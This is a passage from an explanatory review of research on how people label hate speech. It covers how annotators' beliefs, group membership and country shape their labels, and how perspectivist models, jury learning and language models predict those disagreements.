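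They also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes and traits: racist beliefs, support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, traditional values, empathy, altruism, and "language purism", the belief that there is one correct way to use English. The questions about racist beliefs came from an established scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table gives correlations between some of these measures and ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to find the posts more offensive.

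| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | None found | None found |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | None found | None found |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | None found | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | None found | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | None found | 0.11 |

Participants with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings between participants. This is less surprising given that some of the posts express much the same opinions that the questionnaire measures, and people seldom call their own opinions racist. Still, a developer who recruits annotators without asking about their opinions could get quite different labels depending on who signs up.

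The participants' race mattered much less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to rate African American English as more toxic than Black participants did, but found no difference. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

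People with traditional values were more lenient than others toward the anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A different threshold can't explain this, because a lower one would make someone stricter about both. The two groups seem to have used different criteria, and in that case erasing one group's label from a model leaves much of the other's in place. The correlations are modest, though, and the participants rated offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech.

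In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two Black annotators, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. This time conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, perhaps partly because some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Annotators who were more conservative were especially likely to call a post racist when it contained the reclaimed form of the n-word. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people regard any mention of race as racist.

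Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

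### Members and non-members of the targeted group

If labels depend on the annotator, a developer might give priority to the people a post targets. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, built a dataset to make this possible. They took 2,520 of ToxiGen's machine-written posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. GPT-4o then wrote a comment to precede each post and another to follow it, in both a harmful and a benign version. After discarding poor results, the researchers added 4,302 items with context, which brought the total to 6,822.

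The study used 828 annotators recruited in the United States. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each item from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group, which gave about 40,000 ratings. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

The two panels reached different verdicts on 27.5% of items, but some of this disagreement would arise by chance. Suppose 70% of group members and 70% of non-members find a certain post toxic. A panel of three members and a panel of three non-members, each deciding by majority, would still disagree about that post 34% of the time. The 27.5% therefore overstates how far members and non-members differ.

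The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because chance would make non-members too strict about as often as too lenient. For most groups, non-members were more often too strict, calling a post toxic when members did not. This was especially common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and it also happened with posts about Black people. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. A developer who relied on non-members would probably remove too much speech about some groups and too little about others.

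Context reduced disagreement between the panels over posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because non-members missed more of the harm that members saw. One explanation is that half the added comments were deliberately harmful, so they gave annotators something new to disagree about. The comments also left out who wrote the post, the context that matters most for a reclaimed slur.

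Suvarna and colleagues then tested how well existing classifiers matched the targeted groups' judgments on 669 items. They also trained the model Llama-3.1-8B on the rest of the dataset, using labels from group members, non-members, or a majority vote of both.

| Classifier | Agreement with the targeted group |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 64.3% |
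| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on non-members' labels | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on members' labels | 75.2% |

About 40% of the items in the dataset were toxic, so a program that labeled everything harmless would have scored around 60%, slightly better than Perspective. On items with added context, Perspective scored 57.3% and the model trained on members' labels scored 74.5%.

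Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels should be the gold standard, but their results support this only weakly. Training on members' labels raised the model's score by 10.9 percentage points, while training on non-members' labels raised it by 8.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on this kind of text, regardless of who labeled it. Members' labels outperformed the majority vote by 0.3 points, or about two test items.

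A better argument for their conclusion is that they asked annotators whether a post would be toxic *to the targeted group*, and members have better evidence about that than outsiders do. But the dataset can't show how members judge reclaimed slurs in real life, because the posts were written by a language model rather than by people who might have belonged to the group.

### Three slurs and the people they target

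In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) question whether belonging to a group is enough to produce reliable labels. They collected about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) or the b-word, added examples from existing datasets, and selected 100 texts for each slur. Six Black annotators labelled the texts with the n-word, six LGBTQ+ annotators labelled those with the f-word, and nine women labelled those with the b-word.

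For each text, the annotators said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context the writer used it. They also said whether, if the writer belonged to the group, the slur would be reclaimed as an expression of pride, as a sign of camaraderie, or as neither. They then said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not.

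The next table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

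All of these are low, but the negative value for the n-word may exaggerate the disagreement. If annotators want to report nearly everything an outsider writes with that word, they agree most of the time, but chance agreement is also high. For example, if 95% of answers are "yes", two random answers match 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would give an alpha of about −0.05.

Some of the disagreement came from texts that were hard to understand. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. Several texts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for a cigarette. Some annotators could not imagine certain texts as reclaimed, which made the question about kinds of reclamation difficult to answer.

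Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For each text, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report the text, then averaged the differences.

| Slur | Average gap if the author is a member | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
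| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For texts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores fit the annotators' judgments far better assuming an outsider had written the text. It gave every such text a score of at least 0.40. For the b-word, which American speakers now use widely, the scores fit slightly better assuming a woman had written the text. Perspective also made errors that have little to do with anyone's values. For example, its score for a post in British slang about smoking 20 cigarettes at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if a group member had written it.

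These gaps depend on treating the score as the probability that a person would report the text, an interpretation Hartmann and colleagues reject. A scorer that simply gives a high score to every text containing the n-word would also seem to assume that the writers are outsiders. But which explanation is right matters little to a Black user whose post is removed.

### Why the targeted group has no single answer

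The annotators in this study often had to guess what the author intended, and better information would presumably have settled some of their disagreements. But they still disagreed when Chance and colleagues told them whether to treat the author as a member of the group. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest reasons for disagreement that more context would not remove.

Personal history is one influence on how people label these words. Both women interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it mostly as an insult to women, and encountered reclaimed uses later, at college or on social media. They also noticed that older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to reclaim it. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs more often than the n-word. Similar differences occur on a larger scale between countries.

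Another difficulty is deciding who belongs to the targeted group. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as reclaimed by gay men who are not trans. A gay man using the word was not clearly speaking as a member of the interviewee's own group, as the interviewee saw it, even though a dataset would probably put both in the category "LGBTQ+". A text can also target several groups at once. Of the 300 texts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and one annotator of the b-word was uncomfortable judging texts that also attacked groups she did not belong to.

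People who share an identity can hold different beliefs, and in Sap and colleagues' study, annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. A developer who recruits only Black annotators still has to choose among people with different views of free speech, swearing and the n-word. A majority vote would still override the Black annotators who disagreed with most of the group.

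The study is too small to show how much Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women in general disagree among themselves. Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through organizations for people who work in AI, and say they did not aim for a representative sample. The annotators were probably more alike in education and profession than members of these groups usually are, so an unusually varied sample is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

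Experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites an earlier study in which two professional moderators labelled the same comments, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.46.

The targeted group's judgement is still useful because its members can recognise uses that outsiders misread, and they are harmed when a system gets it wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target, but warn that the work exposes those annotators to repeated slurs and threats against themselves. The researchers ask for proper pay, content warnings and mental health support as a minimum.

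### What most datasets leave out

Developers usually can't tell whose judgement a dataset contains. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. The creators of 78 datasets reported nothing about their annotators' demographics, and those of 23 didn't define what the annotators were labelling.

Dataset creators who reported annotator demographics most often gave age, gender or language. Only six datasets included sexual orientation, which is needed to tell whether gay annotators judged the slurs against gay people. Only three included political leanings, although these had one of the stronger correlations with ratings of anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study. For nearly all existing datasets, then, nobody can check whether the labels would change with a different mix of political views among annotators.

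The survey also counted how dataset creators settled disagreements. They used a simple majority vote for 48 datasets, brought in additional annotators for 27, held meetings to discuss disputed texts for eight, and discarded some or all of the texts on which annotators disagreed for another nine. Discarding these texts makes a dataset look more consistent than its annotators were. It probably also removes many reclaimed slurs, so a classifier trained on the remaining texts would learn about slurs mainly from hostile uses.

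Meetings at least give annotators a chance to explain themselves, and Wang and her co-authors think dataset creators should use them more. They accept a single label in prescriptive annotation, but object that in descriptive annotation it destroys the range of opinion the creator set out to collect.

### Agreement on severe cases

People may disagree mainly about mild or ambiguous posts and agree about the worst ones. A developer could then remove the worst without choosing between groups. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its 36 trained annotators used Twitter's written policy to sort 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 into hate speech, merely offensive language and neutral text. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, but the paper reports that it was highest for the more extreme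 forms of hate speech. It also cites surveys in which public support for action was broadest in those cases.

Two annotators then sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent ones. Violent tweets called for physical harm or extermination, or made direct threats. The annotators' kappa was 0.65, so they usually agreed on which tweets were violent. That is easier than deciding whether a tweet is hate speech at all.

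Other datasets give a less tidy picture. In the test portion of HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the posts whose final label was "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of tweets in Amharic, found the same order. All five annotators agreed on 31% of offensive tweets, 38% of hateful ones and 49% of normal ones. In both datasets, annotators agreed more about hate speech than about offensive language, but they agreed most about harmless text. (The middle category has a built-in disadvantage, because annotators can confuse it with either of the others.)

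Some of these disputes would not matter to a developer who wanted to remove both hate speech and offensive language. In 42.6% of the disputed HateXplain posts, all three annotators labelled the post either hate speech or offensive and disagreed only about which. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator labelled the post normal while another chose one of those two labels, so combining the two would not resolve the disagreement.

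People also disagree about severity. *HateBR* (2021) reports 75% agreement among annotators on whether Brazilian Instagram comments were offensive, but only 47% on how offensive they were. A developer who defined the core as "the most severe cases" would therefore need another disputed judgement to find them.

Annotators agree more when they can rely on concrete features of a post. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that annotators disagreed more about hateful posts than about others, but tended to agree when a hateful post named a social group. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a pilot study of online comments in Malta, one set of annotators judged whether each comment was hate speech under the definition in Maltese criminal law. Another set answered narrower questions, such as whether the comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority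 and whether it contained a suggestion or threat, and the researchers used those answers to determine which comments were hate speech. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the narrower questions.

A developer could combine these features and define the core as explicit threats or calls for violence against a named group. Most people would probably accept that such speech is hateful, but the core would be small. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples from eight languages, only 60 of the 706 hateful tweets were violent, and in English one of 58. The rest included dehumanising insults and demands to exclude a group from public life. Removing only the core would therefore leave the calm essay against an ethnic group's right to vote, as well as every slur that came without a threat, whether its author was reclaiming the word or attacking someone with it.

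## Models that predict each annotator instead of the majority

Developers have an alternative to majority vote, called perspectivism, for the many disputed posts outside a core of explicit threats. Researchers who take this approach treat annotators' disagreement as information that data and models should keep, and they train models to predict how annotators will split or how each one will vote.

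Suppose five annotators label a post containing a reclaimed slur. Three belong to the group the slur targets, and two are outsiders. Both outsiders and one member call the post hateful, but the other two members don't. The majority label is "hateful", which hides that most of the members disagreed.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, which here is 0.6 for "hateful". To train a classifier on it, researchers need a loss that accepts targets between 0 and 1. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

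loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to "hateful", and q is the target, which is 1 under majority vote and 0.6 with the soft label.

| Predicted probability | Loss under majority vote | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Under majority vote, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain of the majority label, even though two of the five annotators disagreed. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.6 and almost three times as high when it predicts 0.99. A classifier trained on the five votes separately, but with only one output, would also learn to predict 0.6, because averaging the five losses gives the same formula.

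Like the average of two groups' labels, a soft label doesn't record which annotators objected.

### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output. A shared language model, BERT, turns the post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a small layer of their own that converts those numbers into a predicted vote. The loss for a post adds up the losses for the people who labelled it. If annotators 1 to 3 called the example post hateful, the loss is

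−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ln p₃ − ln(1 − p₄) − ln(1 − p₅)

A model that predicts 0.9 for the first three people and 0.1 for the other two has an average loss of 0.11 per vote. A classifier with one output can't get its average loss below 0.67 on this post, because it has to make the same prediction for all five people.

Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, and on Reddit posts labelled for six emotions. They took the majority of the predicted votes for each post, and the results matched or beat those of a classifier trained on majority labels in all seven tasks. The spread of predicted votes also tracked disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, so a platform could use it to pick out posts for human review.

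One likely reason for the good results is that majority labels can contradict each other. If two posts contain the same phrase but different annotators label them, one post may be labelled hateful and the other harmless, even though every annotator was consistent. A model with a separate output for each annotator can learn each person's consistent view.

### Annotator embeddings

Separate layers are practical for 18 people who each labelled thousands of posts, but not for thousands of people who each labelled twenty. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, describe a design that copes better with sparse labels. Each annotator j gets an embedding eⱼ, a short list of numbers that the model learns during training. One shared network φ then combines it with the representation h of the post:

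predicted vote = φ(h, eⱼ)

One number in the list might reflect how strictly a person treats slurs, and another how much swearing they tolerate. People who label posts similarly get similar lists, so the model can apply what it learns from one to the others. A new annotator has no list until they have labelled some posts.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets whoever deploys the classifier, such as a forum's moderator, decide whose predicted votes count. That person specifies traits like gender, race or politics for the seats on an imaginary jury, usually of twelve. The system randomly draws annotators with those traits from the dataset, predicts how each would judge the post, and combines their votes into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's verdict.

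Suppose the model predicts all five votes on the example post correctly, and the jury has three seats. If two seats go to outsiders and one to a member, the verdict is "hateful" whichever member is chosen, because both outsiders vote "hateful". If all three seats go to members, two of them vote "not hateful", and that becomes the verdict. With one outsider and two members, six juries are possible, and four of them would call the post hateful. The system would then report "hateful" and add that a third of the juries disagreed.

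Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The model combines an embedding for each annotator with embeddings for the groups they belong to, so it can make reasonable predictions for someone who rated only 20 comments. The researchers had first fine-tuned the part that processes the text on one of Jigsaw's toxicity datasets, so this model also depends partly on Jigsaw's labels.

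Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as many seats as their share of a large toxicity dataset would imply, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times as many. Their juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. But any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, so an error of 0.62 could still easily change a juror's vote.

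### The 2025 shared task

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions in which teams model annotator disagreement and test their models on the same data. The 2023 competition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the next competition, which had no hate speech data. Its four datasets covered sarcasm (7,036 items), irony in nine languages (18,778), whether two questions mean the same thing (500), and whether one sentence follows from another (500).

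Fifteen teams took part. In one task, they predicted each item's soft label, which is the share of annotators who gave each answer. For irony, the error was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a model predicts 90% "ironic" and 10% "not ironic" when annotators split 60 to 40, its error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Annotators rated sarcasm from 1 to 6, so the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the predicted shares must move to match the actual ones. In the other task, the teams predicted each annotator's answer. The error was the share of wrong predictions or, for ratings on a scale, the average distance from the annotator's rating as a fraction of the scale's length.

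The table compares the lowest error in each task with the error from always giving the most frequent answer. Soft-label errors are not comparable between rows.

| Dataset | Annotators | Soft labels: best | Soft labels: most frequent | Individual answers: best | Individual answers: most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
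| Same question | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Sentence follows | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The largest improvements came on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled everything and explained their answers, and the best systems used those explanations. The Irony dataset, with 506 annotators and no explanations, is probably closest to a typical hate speech dataset. The best system there still got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

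The Opt-ICL system came first overall in both tasks. Its developers fine-tuned a large language model on each dataset, then gave it as many examples of an annotator's past answers as would fit in the prompt. The examples helped a lot, but adding the annotator's demographics made almost no difference. The top three systems all predicted individual answers first and derived the soft labels from them. Leonardelli and colleagues caution that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well any system would predict a new annotator's answers.

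### Whose votes are hardest to predict

A perspectivist model is most useful if it can predict dissenters, since a majority vote already represents everyone else. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 algorithms, including a version of Davani and colleagues' model, could do this on 46 English datasets, several of which covered hate speech. For each annotator, it compared the algorithms' errors with how often other people gave a different answer to the same text.

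The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with others. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error, measured as a share of the squared range of the scale. If the predictions and labels were all yes or no, that would mean 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. The number of texts a person had labelled made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

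Some of this effect may come from careless annotators, because someone who clicks at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict. But if principled dissenters are also harder to predict, a moderator who uses jury learning and adds jurors for their different views would be adding the people whose votes the model is most likely to get wrong.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement between annotators. This advice suits prescriptive annotation, but following it in descriptive annotation would remove some of the disagreement the model is supposed to learn.

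### What demographics add

Jury learning selects jurors by their traits, so it depends on how well those traits predict a person's votes. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID did not clearly improve them further.

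Demographics did not help predict the votes of annotators who were not in the training data. The earlier improvement had come mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them. The model had learned how particular people vote but very little about how age or race relates to votes.

Two later studies suggest that demographics are more useful under some conditions. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) divided a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 ways. Demographics helped more when annotators mostly agreed about the training posts, when there was more training data, and when the test annotators' combinations of traits had also appeared in training. They also helped more when annotators disagreed about the test posts, but this effect almost vanished when Cai and Zafarani dropped the label "unclear"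 and kept only "hateful" and "not hateful".

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses demographics only when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of that prediction, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for certainty. A prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97, so demographics can change it considerably, while a prediction of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 and hardly changes. With one language model as the base, this raised the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.874 on hate speech and from 0.716 to 0.757 on a smaller dataset about offensiveness. The improvement on hate speech is too small to matter much in practice.

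Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why demographics can carry real information and still seem useless. They treat each vote as the sum of three parts:

vote = average view of the post + effect of the person's demographics + personal remainder

Much of the disagreement between annotators is personal, and demographics can't predict it. In three datasets, no single trait, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between annotators judging the same text. Two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

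Variation between individuals averages out over many people, so the better of two models is easier to identify when they predict a group's average vote. Suppose 60% of all annotators call a post hateful, but 70% of one group do. A model that ignores the group predicts 0.6 for each member, and its average squared error is 0.22. A model that uses the group's rate predicts 0.7, and its error is still 0.21 because individual votes vary. If both models instead predict the average vote of 100 members, their squared errors are about 0.012 and 0.002.

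When Wang and colleagues told language models about annotators' demographics and asked the models to reason about the likely effect, accuracy on individual votes hardly changed (0.588, compared with 0.587 without demographics), but the squared error in predicting the average of all annotators fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

This largely reconciles the new results with the earlier ones. A developer who knows only a person's race and age still can't predict much about how that person will label a text. This is consistent with Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs mattered more than race. Estimating a group's average view is easier, but that average hides members who disagree with most of their group.

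### Estimating a group's view with a language model

Collecting dozens of votes from every group is expensive, so a developer might instead ask a language model what share of a group would call a post hateful. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian et al., 2026) compared such estimates with human votes on 120 online comments. For example, at least 50 women had said whether they themselves found each comment toxic, and the researchers treated the average of their votes as the correct answer. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average vote of three to five women.

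This result is less strange than it sounds, because a few votes are a poor guide to a percentage. If the true share is p, the average of k random votes has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) / k

For p = 0.6, the expected squared error of the human estimate is 0.24 with one vote and 0.048 with five. A model that is always wrong by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than the error from five votes even though the model's estimate is rather bad. More voters would reduce the human error, but asking the same model again mostly repeats its mistake.

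The result matters for datasets such as ModelCitizens, which had three members of the targeted group rate each item. But Amin and colleagues compared models with people only on the views of women, men and non-binary people in the United States. In a second dataset, the model's error grew as groups became more specific, and it was generally larger for smaller racial groups. People also did better than most models at identifying comments that non-binary people and men judge differently. A model is therefore often least reliable for the groups whose views are hardest to collect. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the participation of the people they affect, even when the model's estimates are accurate.

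Reasoning before answering does not always help a model predict how annotators will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Both kinds of model predicted what share of annotators would choose a label. On posts where at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.

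For hate speech alone, the difference was smaller. On contested posts from Gab, the reasoning models' estimates were off by 22 percentage points on average. Ordinary models were off by 23 points when they answered immediately and by 21 when they wrote out some reasoning first. In a small sample, Ni and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models' output was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, whereas the ordinary models' output took people's different backgrounds into account.

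These were early reasoning models, but Amin and colleagues found a similar problem in some newer ones. With reasoning turned on, these models tended to shift from estimating what a group thinks to judging whether a comment met a definition of toxicity. The prompts that worked for Wang and colleagues told the model to reason about the annotator, which may explain why reasoning helped there.

### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

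One objection to perspectivism is that some disagreement is just error. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has the same independent chance of being a mistake, a chance of about 15% would produce this much inconsistency. Even a perfect model of a person's views would then mispredict about 15% of their votes.

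Unclear instructions cause disagreement too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies. The models tended to disagree about the same texts as the students, and clarifying a vague rule increased agreement in both groups. A critic could reasonably say that a developer should fix the instructions before building a model to predict each annotator's labels.

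Perspectivists accept that errors exist, and some have tried to separate them from differences of opinion. In the shared task's dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and, in a second round, judged whether each label and explanation were valid. A label that no annotator judges valid in the second round is probably a mistake. This takes much more work than collecting labels alone, and the competition used only the first round.

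Better instructions also leave differences in values unresolved. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give the example "I hate boomers". Its meaning is clear, but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. A company could write a rule that excludes generations, and its annotators would then agree on the label without changing their minds.

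The other main objection is that a platform still has to decide what to do with the post. A moderator can't tell whether to remove it just from a prediction that 60% of people find it hateful. Gordon and colleagues agree, which is why they ask for a jury instead of stopping at a percentage. They reply that majority vote also determines whose view wins, but without anyone having chosen whose view that should be. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, goes further and argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective.

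This reply works against majority vote in descriptive annotation, but less well against a written policy. If a platform removes a post under a published rule, the user can read the rule and argue that the post complies with it. If a predicted jury decides instead, the user would have to argue about how twelve people might have voted on a post they never saw. Moderators could also manipulate the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change of jurors that would reverse a verdict. It helps moderators see how fragile a decision is, but it could also help them get the verdict they wanted. A platform might do better to use juries while writing its policy, to find out which groups a proposed rule would overrule, and then apply the finished rule to everyone.

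### Predicted votes as a target for concept erasure

None of these researchers used predicted votes as the target of concept erasure, although combining the two methods would be fairly easy. In most datasets, each person labels only a small share of the posts, so few posts have enough votes from every group. A perspectivist model could fill in the missing votes. A researcher could then average the predictions within each group and erase every group's average at once, though this would remove more dimensions from the activations.

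If the annotator model predicted the true probability of each vote on each post, its predictions would have the same covariance with the language model's activations as real votes on those posts, and LEACE would compute the same eraser from either. With imperfect predictions, the eraser removes the annotator model's estimate of each group's view. If the annotator model wrongly predicts that dissenters will vote with the majority, part of what distinguishes their idea of hate speech will stay in the activations, even though the proof of erasure will still hold for the predicted labels.

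## The same posts judged in different countries

A dataset can keep every annotator's vote and still represent only one country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) lists seven earlier English datasets of hateful or toxic posts. Six give no location for their annotators, and the seventh used people in the United States and Canada. To find out how much location matters, the researchers had people in five English-speaking countries label the same posts.

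### Five countries, one set of posts

The CREHate dataset contains 1,580 posts, of which 980 come from an older, mostly American collection. For the other 600, the researchers asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups face hatred there and what hateful words people use for them. They then searched for those words on Reddit and in YouTube comments on local news, and kept 150 posts from each country.

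The 1,061 annotators came from those four countries and the United States, and read the United Nations' definition of hate speech before labelling. Five people in each country labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority label became that country's label for the post.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa agreed least often, on 74.0%.

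Panels of five people would disagree fairly often even if nationality made no difference. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and drew two random groups of five votes for each post. These groups disagreed about 19% of the time, while pairs of countries disagreed 21.2% of the time on average. Most of the disagreement between countries therefore comes from differences between individuals. The disagreement rate for Singapore and South Africa was still about seven percentage points higher than for the random groups, and the rate for Australia and Britain was lower.

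Some of those seven points may have little to do with culture. Annotators within Singapore and within South Africa agreed with one another less than annotators in the other countries did, which makes a majority vote of five less stable. Singapore's annotators also came from a different recruitment platform than the rest, so a view that looks Singaporean may partly reflect who uses that platform.

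Agreement also varied with the source of the posts. On average, a pair of countries agreed on 80.5% of the older, mostly American posts but only 76.2% of the posts collected locally. A developer who tests a classifier only on American posts would probably underestimate how much countries disagree.

Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts to look for reasons for the disagreements. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common single reason, as in "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive subjects. But the researchers inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the annotators, and sarcasm and personal bias could also divide annotators from the same country.

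### Whose labels the models matched

Lee and colleagues then asked several language models whether each post was hateful, and compared the answers with each country's labels.

| Country | Agreement among its annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | GPT-4's accuracy on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.46 | 80.6% |
| Britain | 0.43 | 79.7% |
| Australia | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 0.35 | 78.0% |
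| Singapore | 0.34 | 74.7% |

GPT-4 did best on labels from the countries where annotators agreed most. Noisier labels in the other countries could explain the gap, but it remained when the researchers kept only posts on which a country's five annotators were unanimous. On those posts, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of American labels and 87.1% of Singaporean ones. OPT was the only one of the other four models that also did best on American labels and worst on Singaporean ones. Flan-T5 matched American labels slightly less often than any other country's.

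Naming the country in the question did not help. When the researchers asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4's accuracy on Singapore's labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

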